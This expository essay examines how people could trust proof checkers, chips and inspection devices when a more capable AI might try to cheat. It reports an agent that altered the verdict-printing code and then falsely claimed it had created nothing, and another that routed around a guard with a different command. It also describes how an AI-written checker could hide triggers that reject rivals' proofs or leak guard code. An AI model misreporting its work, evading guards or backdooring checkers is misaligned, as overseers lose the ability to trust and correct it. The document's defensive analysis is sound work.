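Kumar and colleagues also suggest running the verified checker's correctness proof through the checker itself. This would be a good test, since it might well expose an honest mistake. They add that it could not rule out a checker broken in just the way needed to miss the error in that proof.

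### Lean4Lean and MetaRocq

Lean and Rocq have projects with similar aims, but their logics are more complicated and the work is harder. Mario Carneiro wrote the checker Lean4Lean in Lean so that people could prove things about the checker. *Lean4Lean* reports that the program can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Work on Lean4Lean exposed one bug in the official kernel, but the program also inherited the Collatz bug.

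A finished proof of correctness should have exposed the inherited bug. But in 2024 Carneiro had proved only some basic properties of Lean's logic and had not yet written a full specification of inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. A checker written for verification is no safer than any other on features the proof doesn't yet cover.

Carneiro also found a mistake in his own earlier proof that Lean's logic has "unique typing", which means that if an expression has two types, those types are equal. The proof sorted the logic's derivations into numbered levels. It required that substituting an expression from level j into one from level i give a result at the higher of the two levels, but one can only show that the result is at level i + j. So unique typing became a conjecture again. Carneiro's proof that Lean's logic is consistent still holds, because it can avoid unique typing, but a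 proof that the checker is correct needs unique typing in some form. The consistency proof was for Lean 3 and doesn't directly apply to all of Lean 4's new features.

That consistency proof also assumes more than Candle's does. It relies on standard set theory plus any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Most set theorists would accept the extra assumption.

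MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) is a description of Rocq's logic written in Rocq, together with a verified kernel. Its developers assume as an axiom that every calculation in the logic eventually ends. They cannot prove this in Rocq, because it implies that the logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem Rocq cannot prove its own consistency. Candle's proof needs its assumption about sets for the same reason.

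Candle's logic is simple enough that its developers could finish their proof, but most recent computer-checked mathematics is in Lean, and in 2022 Candle could run most but not all of the files that HOL Light loads when it starts. A mathematician might reasonably decide that the extra certainty isn't worth the trouble. But people making an agreement with a more capable AI could require it to write its proofs in higher-order logic, and the AI would then do most of the extra work.

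## Checkers written entirely by AI agents

AI agents have already written a set of verified checkers, including every definition, proof and line of code. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, described the project in November 2026. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, nearly always Claude Opus 5.5. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the rest.

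The checkers test certificates from solvers, like the two-step refutation of the four clauses about the guard. The project treats every agent as a possible cheat, because an agent rewarded for passing a check has a reason to look for an easy way to pass it. Philipp cites an earlier system in which a model learned to pass by assuming a falsehood, which lets anything be proved.

### One specification and two checkers

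For each kind of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle that defines what a formula means and which steps a certificate may contain. They then proved in Isabelle that if the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's answer is right. The first checker is a slow program that Isabelle generated from these definitions.

Other agents wrote a second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct. Verus does not accept specifications in Isabelle's language, so the agents translated the specification into Verus's language line by line. Reviews and tests suggest that the translation matches the original, but nobody has proved it.

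The two checkers are built with different compilers, so a change hidden in one compiler would affect only one of them. They are less independent than two programs written by strangers, because the same family of models wrote both, and the agents that wrote the second could read the definitions behind the first.

The specification also needs protection from the agents. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a forum post from January 2026, points out that nobody can repair a broken proof by changing the theorem, whereas many changes to ordinary software also change what the software is supposed to do. An agent that cannot prove its program correct could therefore weaken the specification until the proof becomes easy. In Philipp's project, agents cannot edit a specification after its review. An agent that finds a frozen specification unworkable can report the problem, with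 evidence, but somebody else has to decide. A separate agent also rebuilds everything from scratch and repeats the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count.

To decide whether a program meets its specification, Verus sends formulas to z3, a solver that de Moura co-wrote before creating Lean, and accepts every "unsatisfiable" answer without checking it. This is a weakness, because researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in z3. The agents therefore altered z3 to write a certificate for each such answer, and ran the new checkers on the certificates. An answer counts only if a checker that came from Isabelle also accepts it. This avoids circularity, because the Rust checkers were themselves verified using Verus and z3, while the checkers from Isabelle need neither.

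### What the agents wrote and what people must still trust

The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. While verifying 20 Rust packages, Verus sent 3,726 queries to z3, and the checkers certified all the answers. However, 3,533 of those queries came from verifying the three Rust checkers themselves, and the rest came from small examples. Philipp says the result does not predict how the method would do on other people's code.

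The project also covers answer-set solvers. Users write rules, and the solver looks for a set of facts that obeys them and in which no fact depends on itself for support. Security analysts use these solvers to search for attacks on a protocol, or for the cheapest set of countermeasures. The agents altered a solver called clingo to produce certificates for the answers "there is no attack" and "nothing cheaper exists". Both checkers accepted 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that could produce a certificate.

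Verification did not make the checkers slow. The one for ordinary logical formulas was as fast as the fastest unverified checker and about eight times faster than cake_lpr, a checker built with CakeML. But cake_lpr's proof covers its machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the ordinary Rust compiler to translate it correctly.

Each checker comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything its users must still trust. Part of the list is other people's software, including Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, and the part of Verus that translates Rust. The rest is the project's own:

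| Trusted part | Lines | Did a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 | yes |
| Copies of them for Verus | 2,538 | yes |
| Programs that read the input to the Isabelle checkers and run them | 5,649 | no |
| Program that reads the input to one Rust checker | 1,659 | no |
| Code through which the Rust checkers read files and print verdicts | 1,150 | no |
| Tools that police the agents | 1,357 | no |

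People therefore reviewed about 5,000 lines instead of more than 130,000, but users must also trust nearly 10,000 lines that no human reviewed. Philipp relies on second implementations and heavy testing to check the programs that read input. One of these programs, which does arithmetic on computer words and fractions, has no second implementation. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in it, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to a false result, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18. Users should read this code themselves if its author might want to deceive them.

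### Faults in tools that people had relied on

Comparing the new checkers with established tools exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of these defects was the missing conflict test in lrat-check, which appeared in 229 cases during testing.

Another checker, lrat-trim, mishandled clauses like "x or not x". Such a clause is always true, so it doesn't constrain x. But lrat-trim could treat it as forcing x to be true, and so it accepted a proof that a formula was unsatisfiable even though setting x to false satisfies it.

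A third checker, drat-trim, wrongly read numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it read "010" as eight. Given the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false", it treated both as being about variable 8 and accepted a proof that they contradict each other. The new checkers read "010" as ten and reject the proof.

The solver z3 reported that there was no set that contains 0, has only members of {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is such a set. The answer-set solver inside clingo reported "unsatisfiable" for a problem with two solutions, and in another case reported a solution as optimal when a better one existed.

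The defect in a solver called Sundance is the most instructive for people who plan to check an AI's proofs. Suppose a file states that x = 1, withdraws that statement, and then states that x = 2. The answer should be "satisfiable". Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable", and produced a certificate showing that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's own checker for ordinary logical formulas correctly accepts this certificate, because the reasoning is valid, but the certificate doesn't answer the question in the file. A checker has to read the question from the original file instead of accepting the solver's version of it.

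Philipp reported most of the defects on 18 November. Within three days, the maintainers of the answer-set solver had fixed both of its defects, and z3's maintainers had closed all three of their reports, two with a fix. Someone had already reported the lrat-check fault and proposed a repair, but the fault was still there.

The AI-written checkers rejected every bad certificate that the older checkers had wrongly accepted. This is better evidence for the value of verification than for the value of AI authorship, since the three faulty checkers had not been proved correct.

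### A test with planted defects

Philipp next wanted to know which safeguard, if any, would stop a deliberate attempt to get a false claim accepted. The first plan was to let AI agents attack the system freely, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one agent altered the code that prints the verdict, then said in its final report that it had created nothing.

The project switched to a fixed list of defects, which an agent wrote and planted openly:

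| Type of planted defect | Planted | Accepted at first | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Fault in the translation into solver queries | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

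The checkers and the translation validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the tools that policed the agents' work let through 14 of 17. Philipp traced the failures to six gaps. Three were in tools that covered less than they should have, one in the protection of specifications and two in the search for skipped proofs. The other three were missing safeguards. Nothing detected empty tests, prevented changes to the code that prints the verdict, or required anyone to run the translation validator, which had run only because the agents' instructions mentioned it.

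The zeros in the last column are weak evidence, because the agents had this list of attacks when they wrote the repairs, and the list includes only attacks that somebody has thought of. After the first repair, an outside reviewer came up with two of the three changes to the verdict-printing code, and both got past that repair.

A more basic weakness of the policing tools is that they run under the same computer account as the agents they police. Philipp concedes that they would not stop an agent that set out to disable them. Even a cooperative agent, when a guard blocked it from deleting some leftovers from an attack, tried a different command that the guard didn't cover. A permission system outside the project stopped it. People who let a more capable AI write their checker would need to keep the specifications, the manifest and the final tests on machines that the AI cannot write to.

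### Backdoors that a specification permits

One class of attack had no planted defects, because no mechanical test in the project could have caught it. The specification for the simplest checker, the one for ordinary logical formulas, makes a single demand. For every formula F and certificate P:

If the checker accepts P as a refutation of F, then F is unsatisfiable.

This specification is all that people need to trust the checker when it accepts a certificate, but it doesn't require the checker to accept anything. A program that rejects every certificate meets the specification. So does a program that behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger and then rejects good certificates, or one that sends a copy of everything it reads to someone else. A dishonest author could write such a program and attach a genuine proof that it meets the specification, and even a flawless proof checker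 would accept that proof.

Philipp did not build any of these programs. The argument is based on what the theorem states and what each safeguard examines. Apart from performance tests, only 14 worked examples constrain which certificates the checker must accept, and they would not include a secret trigger. Another of the project's experiments, in which a program made small changes to verified code, supports the argument. Of the 492 altered versions that compiled, verification caught 396 and missed 96. The only fault in 32 of those 96 was that they rejected more than they should, which the proofs do not rule out.

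Whether a wrongful rejection does harm depends on what people do after it. If the AI asks to start a copy of itself and the checker rejects a good proof, the copy stays off. But suppose the agreement says that nobody may install a new guard without an accepted proof that it works, and human engineers find a weakness in the current guard and write a better one. An AI that wrote the checker could have made it reject proofs about better guards, so the weak guard would stay. If several AI systems need approval, the one that wrote the checker could also have made it reject its rivals' proofs.

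If a checker wrongly rejects a certificate, anyone who believes the certificate is good can take it to another checker, and a disagreement will show that something is wrong. A checker that copies its input could leak the guard's source code, or the secret tests that people use to examine the AI's work, without leaving any such evidence. Keeping the checker on an isolated machine and letting out only its verdict would block most of these leaks.

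Philipp suggests asking for more in the specification, for example a completeness theorem or an argument about hidden outputs. Completeness would mean that the checker accepts every valid certificate. Write valid(F, P) if every step in P follows by the rules and the last step adds the empty clause. The specification could then demand:

The checker accepts P as a refutation of F if and only if valid(F, P).

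People would still need to prove that only unsatisfiable formulas have valid certificates, which gives the old guarantee. The new requirement also fixes the checker's verdict for every input, so a secret trigger cannot change it. A checker sometimes runs out of memory, so the theorem needs an exception for that case. Readers have to make sure the exception isn't wide enough to allow such a trigger.

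The stronger theorem still allows the program to secretly copy its input. Preventing this requires another clause, which says that the program's only output is one verdict. A program that met this clause could still send a message by varying how long it takes to answer. Each added clause excludes a kind of backdoor that somebody has thought of, and no mechanical test can show that every kind has been excluded.

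Reviewing what the agents did write down is also hard. They wrote a specification for an internal language that Verus uses, and it failed four of its six reviews. The project's own validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer built a false query that the system reported as both validated and certified. The official published standard for solver input also has errors. Its definition of one arithmetic operation has a misplaced parenthesis, and its definition of another, read literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

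Many of the project's reviewers were also AI agents. Philipp calls them independent because they could not see one another's output, but admits that models from one family may make the same mistakes, and recommends adding reviewers from a second family. A second family would help with unintentional errors. If the concern is that the AI might deliberately leave a gap in the specification, people need to review it themselves, or at least not rely on copies of that AI.

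The Isabelle specification they would have to read is 26 lines long for the simplest checker and 895 for the one that handles arithmetic on computer words and fractions. People worried about hidden gaps could insist on proofs in the simplest format. But they would also need to know that the formula in the certificate correctly represents their question about the guard, and a specification of that translation would be much longer than 26 lines.

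### Proofs for 123 libraries and a compression program

Larger projects show how many questions a true theorem can leave unanswered. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing test programs, which feed unusual inputs to a library, into specifications. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed.

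The proofs are about compiled code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If a corrupted compiler had added something that broke a proved property, the proof would have failed. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip 2026) gives the same reason for verifying the executables that ordinary PCs run.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or a memory error, on inputs under 64 MB. That excludes many of the faults that attackers exploit. But Thompson's login program also exits normally when someone types the secret password, so a proof of this kind would not have exposed the backdoor. The proofs also don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that load while a program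 runs, or hardware that misbehaves.

In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal specification of Python. To test the specification, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known special cases. People can test a specification this way when they have a trusted program to compare it with, but they have no such program for a guard that nobody has built before.

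AI also wrote the verified compression program that Gopinathan was testing when he found a fault in Lean's runtime. Ten agents wrote the program and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then told Claude to attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that nearly 106 million test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code.

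They did find a second bug, in the part that opens ZIP files. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part. The theorem about compression covers only data that the program itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to a hostile file made by somebody else. On its own, the theorem would even allow a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged.

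Cody Gunton described a similar case in May 2026. In October 2025, Succinct Labs had announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, which produces short proofs that a program ran correctly. Researchers later found gaps in that verification beyond the ones already known. Keles (2026) is optimistic about such proofs but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

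### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code with the usual bugs. This is right for whatever the theorem covers, provided the checker is sound, but Lean's was not in 2026. AI has also made such proofs easy enough to produce that we can demand them for nearly everything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think the bottleneck has therefore moved to specifications and models.

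Who wrote the checker matters as much as before for anything the theorem doesn't cover. An honest programmer has no reason to add a secret trigger, so the specification doesn't need to rule one out. But a dishonest author can exploit anything the specification allows. The same 26-line specification could therefore be enough for a checker written by a trusted colleague but not for one written by an AI that will later submit its own proofs to it. A dishonest author can also exploit unread code that users must trust, such as the programs that read the input.

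A short theorem statement leaves little room for errors or omissions. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can see at once that this is the right statement and, if the checker is sound, can believe it without reading the proof. The theorem about the guard would need definitions of a copy, of human approval, and of every way out of the machines the guard protects. If the AI drafted those definitions, people would have to check them for omissions as well as errors.

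## Chips made by someone else

A correct program guarantees nothing if the processor running it doesn't follow its instructions. When a proof checker reaches the end of a certificate, it jumps to the code that prints "accepted" if it has found a contradiction, and otherwise continues to the code that prints "rejected". Suppose somebody has altered the processor so that, after some rare event, it always jumps to "accepted". The checker will then accept a worthless proof, even though its source code and executable are correct. The theorem about Candle's machine code doesn't help, because it assumes a processor that behaves as the manual describes. Test programs may not reveal the change either, since the processor can run them all correctly until the rare event occurs.

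### From the design to the factory

Most companies that design chips pay someone else to make them. The usual route, as Yang, Hicks and colleagues describe it in *A2* (2016), is:

1. Engineers write the circuit in a language such as Verilog, often adding blocks from other companies, and test it in simulation.
2. Software translates the circuit into a netlist.
3. The design company or a contractor decides where each component goes and how the wires run. The result is a layout, a file of shapes.
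4. A factory, called a foundry, builds the chips from the layout.
5. The chips are tested, packaged and shipped.

An attacker could interfere at any of these steps. A supplier could hide something in a block it sells, and corrupted design software could add a hidden circuit. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that someone could also change the layout on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage, and that one employee with access to the files could do it without colleagues noticing. Such a malicious change is called a hardware Trojan. An AI could probably reach the files more easily than the machinery.

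### Two changes that are hard to see

Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the dopants in a few existing transistors can sabotage a circuit. The change adds no transistors or wires, so all the wiring looks right. According to Threatpost's *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*, the team tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Such a generator is a good target because nobody knows in advance what its output should be.

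Yang and colleagues explain that changing the dopants fixes a signal permanently at 0 or 1, and that it is hard for an attacker to build a sophisticated trigger this way. A proof checker with a permanently wrong signal would probably fail when people tested it on proofs they knew to be bad.

Yang and colleagues built a Trojan that does have a trigger. Each time the signal on a nearby wire changes, their circuit draws a little charge from the wire and stores it in a capacitor, which slowly leaks. In ordinary use the signal changes so seldom that the charge leaks away. If a program is written to make the signal change rapidly, the capacitor fills, and the circuit then switches the processor into the mode that gives a program full control.

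They had a processor made with this circuit in it. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. By their estimate the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used more than 16,000 microwatts when running the benchmarks, so measuring the chip's power consumption would not have exposed it.

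To use such a trigger against a proof checker, an AI would have to make the checker execute the right pattern of instructions. This would be easier with Candle, which runs programs that users supply, than with a checker that only reads certificates. A certificate still influences which instructions the checker executes, so the AI might find a certificate that activates the trigger. But it would have to predict how the certificate would affect a particular executable, and people could compile the checker differently after the chip was made.

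### Comparing chips with their designs

The most direct way to look for a Trojan is to photograph the chip and compare the images with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations.

Chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do something simple, such as combining two signals. One team made ten changes per chip, some of which added a cell where the original had only filler and some of which replaced one cell with another. The chips already existed, so All About Circuits explains that this team altered the layouts instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch. The other team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to look for differences. Puschner and colleagues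 report these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were replaced cells on the newest chip. The 517 false alarms, many caused by dust or debris, are few enough for people to examine one by one. The searchers found every added cell, so this method would probably also find a circuit like Yang's, which has to occupy space that should be empty.

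But the first team chose its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the ones that are hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out which cells look alike, comparing the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. Their method found all the changes in the original test, including the three the first study had missed. It also showed that each generation had at least one pair of cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same from the back. The 28 nm chip had five pairs that their method could not tell apart.

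In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For example, a buffer passes a signal unchanged, while an inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Dorschel and colleagues designed a version of a small open-source processor in which two such swaps made every check of a program's privileges succeed. They simulated this processor but did not have it made.

Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary testing could expose a change that is always active. A Trojan that waits for a trigger would need many more swaps, so a change small enough to escape the microscope is more likely to fail a test. Anyone can identify the look-alike pairs of cells in advance, so designers can also avoid using them. This would not stop changes to dopants. Some microscope techniques can reveal those changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying these techniques to a whole chip would be costly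 and difficult.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so people can't inspect the one they use. Suppose they order 20 identical chips, pick one at random to run the checker, and inspect the other 19. If the attacker altered two or more, they will inspect at least one altered chip. If the attacker altered only one, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is the one in use. So an attack that the microscope can reveal goes undetected at most 5% of the time. If the microscope can't reveal the alteration, the attacker can alter all 20 chips without the inspection detecting it.

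All these comparisons assume that the layout is clean. If the AI altered the layout before it went to the foundry, the chips will still match it, just as independent builds match when everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Other methods, such as measuring power consumption, have a similar weakness if they rely on a chip assumed to be good. Designers can try to leave attackers less room. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers, but even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

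### Chips that their owners can inspect

Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, wants owners to be able to check their own chips without destroying them. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip through its back while it is still in the finished product. Huang (2023) calls this method IRIS.

The pictures show the large and medium-sized features of a chip but not individual cells, so they would miss both a swapped inverter and a change to dopants. Huang plans to combine the pictures with tests that the chip runs on itself. A Trojan could defeat those tests by detecting them and supplying the expected answers, but it would need extra circuitry to do this, and the pictures can rule out a large block of that. The method works only on some types of chip, although 38C3's *IRIS*, the description of a talk Huang gave in 2024, calls these types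 common.

Huang has also built Precursor, an open device for storing passwords and similar secrets. It uses an FPGA, a configurable chip. Huang says in bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that a dedicated security chip would be much cheaper, but that the makers of those chips give users no way to inspect them. The foundry that makes an FPGA also doesn't know what circuit the owner will load or where on the chip it will go, so it can't easily aim a Trojan at one part of a proof checker.

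### A fast chip that must prove its answers

People could check the chip's results instead of looking for Trojans. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a customer who wants the speed of a modern chip but trusts only a factory with older technology. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) In the paper's system, called Zebra, a fast chip from an untrusted factory does the computation, and a slow chip from the trusted factory sends it queries about the result. If the result is wrong, the fast chip's responses will almost certainly be inconsistent.

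The computation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications, with each layer using only the results of the one below. The inputs are at the bottom and the outputs at the top. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, so numbers wrap round to 0 when they reach p, as hours do on a clock.

The slow chip needs a way to summarise a whole layer in one number. For a layer with two results, 3 and 8, the formula 3 + 5t gives 3 when t = 0 and 8 when t = 1. At t = 10 it gives 53. If the fast chip changed the 8 to a 9, the formula would become 3 + 6t, which gives 63 at t = 10. The two formulas agree only at t = 0, so a random t will almost certainly reveal the change. A larger layer needs a formula with more variables, but the method is the same.

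The slow chip works out this summary for the claimed outputs at a random point. It can't check the summary directly without redoing the computation, so it turns the claim about the top layer into a claim about the layer below. Let W be the formula for one layer and U the formula for the layer below it. Then:

W(q) = sum over all pairs a, b of [ add(q, a, b) × (U(a) + U(b)) + mult(q, a, b) × U(a) × U(b) ]

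When q stands for a particular operation in the upper layer, add(q, a, b) is 1 if that operation adds results a and b, and 0 otherwise. mult(q, a, b) does the same for multiplication. Like W and U, add and mult are formulas that can also be evaluated at random points.

A layer of 16,384 operations has about 268 million pairs, far too many for the slow chip to add up, so it uses the sum-check protocol instead. In a small example, the fast chip claims that g(s, t) = 1 + 2s + 3st adds up to 11 over the four cases where s and t are each 0 or 1.

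1. The fast chip adds up the cases for t but leaves s open, and sends the formula 2 + 7s. The slow chip tries s = 0 and s = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The slow chip picks a random s, say 5. The formula gives 37, so the fast chip must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The fast chip sends g(5, t) as the formula 11 + 15t. The slow chip tries t = 0 and t = 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
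4. The slow chip picks a random t, say 4. The formula gives 71. It works out g(5, 4) for itself, also gets 71, and accepts.

Suppose the fast chip had claimed that the total was 12. The correct formula in step 1 would then fail the check, so the fast chip might send 2 + 8s instead. At s = 5 this gives 42 rather than 37, so the fast chip has another false claim to support. The error goes undetected only if the slow chip, by chance, picks a value where the false formula agrees with the true one.

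Each round deals with one variable, so 28 rounds are enough for the 268 million pairs. After these rounds, the slow chip has claims about U at two random points, and one more exchange combines them into a single claim. The slow chip then repeats the process for the next layer down. At the bottom, it can check the last claim itself because it has the inputs.

For a computation with d layers of G operations each and n outputs, the chance that it accepts a wrong result is less than:

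(log₂ n + 5 × d × log₂ G) / p

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and p = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, this bound is less than one in a thousand trillion. Wahby and colleagues stress that it holds regardless of the fast chip's computing power or strategy, which makes the protocol attractive against a more capable AI. Other protocols of this kind handle a wider range of programs, but they assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for the cheat to solve.

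### When the proof saves effort

Zebra is worthwhile only if the two chips together use fewer resources than a trusted slow chip doing the whole computation. Wahby and colleagues designed the circuits and estimated their resource use by simulation, without having chips made. They found that Zebra beats the slow chip alone if the fast chip's technology is more than a decade ahead and the computation has tens of thousands of operations that fit naturally into layers of arithmetic. For large cases of a calculation used in signal processing, it did two to three times better. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the fast chip and trusting the result.

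These figures leave out the work of calculating the values of add and mult at the random points. The slow chip needs these values, and calculating them takes about as much effort as the computation itself. In Zebra, somebody trustworthy does this in advance and delivers the results on a hard drive. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. The work per machine is small if thousands of machines share the same values.

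Several of the same researchers later called this assumption "preposterous". Their next system, Giraffe, breaks even, with the advance work included, when the fast chip runs about 30 copies of the same calculation on different inputs (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*). Giraffe still needs a large technology gap and a suitable calculation.

### What people must still trust

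Zebra removes the fast chip from the trusted computing base but leaves the slow one in it. Somebody must design the slow chip correctly, and its factory must build it as designed. This is a much smaller task than building a trustworthy modern chip. One design can also check many different computations, because the details of each computation enter only through the values prepared in advance.

People must also trust whoever puts the two chips together. The fast chip must not be able to affect the slow one except by responding to its queries, which may require separate power supplies and shielding. The fast chip must also be unable to communicate with anything else.

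The random numbers must stay secret until the slow chip uses them. If the fast chip in the example had received the value s = 5 in advance, it could have sent a false formula that was correct at 5. In Zebra, the random numbers come from the machine that prepares the hard drive, so a sabotaged random number generator there, like the one in Becker's study, could ruin the scheme. The drive itself doesn't have to be trusted, because the slow chip decrypts its contents and detects any tampering. The complete system, unlike the protocol, therefore depends on encryption that the AI can't break.

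### A slow chip for the proof checker

A proof checker is a poor fit for Zebra because the checker spends its time looking things up in memory and comparing them. Wahby and colleagues explain that such operations become very large when expressed as additions and multiplications. They say it is probably best to run programs like this directly on a trusted processor.

A chip from the 1990s should be fast enough. Lean's official kernel can check all of Mathlib in 34 minutes, so a processor a thousand times slower would take about 24 days, which is an acceptable wait for a few important claims. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller. In the simulations for Zebra, a circuit in 350 nm technology, which dates from the 1990s, took about 11 times as long to multiply two numbers as one in 45 nm technology.

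Memory is a bigger problem than speed, because the AI's proof about the guard fills several gigabytes and old computers had far less memory. The certificate can stay on an untrusted modern drive. If the drive alters it, a correct checker will accept the altered version only if it is also a valid proof. But the checker also has to remember the statement it is checking and the steps it has accepted so far. If these were kept in untrusted memory, the memory could insert a false clause that the checker would treat as proved. The slow chip could detect changes by attaching a cryptographic code to everything it stores there, provided it also checked that the memory had not returned an out-of-date value. This would slow the checker further and, like Zebra's hard drive, would rely on cryptography.

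A slow checker also makes it easier to use several chips. Wahby and colleagues object to ordering the same modern chip from two foundries and comparing the results, because few foundries can make such a chip and those few might collude. Many more factories can make simple processors, or once made them. People could run the checker on five simple processors, each from a different maker, and accept a proof only if all five accept it. They could also have new chips made from the processor design that Lööw and colleagues proved correct, using an older manufacturing process whose cells are easier to inspect.

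Wahby and colleagues also mention the possibility of using a processor from before Trojans became a concern. A processor older than the AI has the same advantage as a compiler older than the AI, and people would likewise have to show that it is genuine. Researchers working on nuclear inspections have chosen processors from the 1970s for a similar reason.

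## Inspection instruments that two nuclear rivals could both trust

Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to build an instrument that two nuclear rivals could both trust. A treaty that limits warheads may let inspectors confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner, the host, dismantles it, but the host won't let them see the design. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off radiation with characteristic energies, so a detector could identify them from outside a container, but the full measurement would reveal too much about the design. The usual proposal is therefore an information barrier, a system that compares the measurement with criteria agreed beforehand and shows only a green or a red light.

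The inspectors then have to decide how far to trust a green light, much as people would have to decide how far to trust a proof checker's "accepted". Alexander Glaser, who studies nuclear disarmament at Princeton, says Russian inspectors saw such a light in the United States in the early 2000s. One of them said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to an account that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

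### What each side has to be sure of

The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, whether through a hidden transmitter or a malfunction. The inspectors must be sure that the light shows the true result. According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001), they need to know that the device is assembled and works as designed, and that it has no hidden features that would let the wrong material pass.

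Either side could easily provide a device that it trusted itself, but the other side would have to trust it too. If the inspectors brought their own sealed device, the host wouldn't know what else it recorded. The host could supply the device instead, but Glaser points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

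Letting both sides examine the device isn't enough for both to trust it, because each will want to examine it last, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. The host may insist on examining it without the inspectors present, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this a prime opportunity for tampering. If the inspectors examined it last, they could add a recorder. Once the device has measured a warhead, it may contain secrets, so the host has a reason to refuse any further inspection.

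### The Trilateral Initiative

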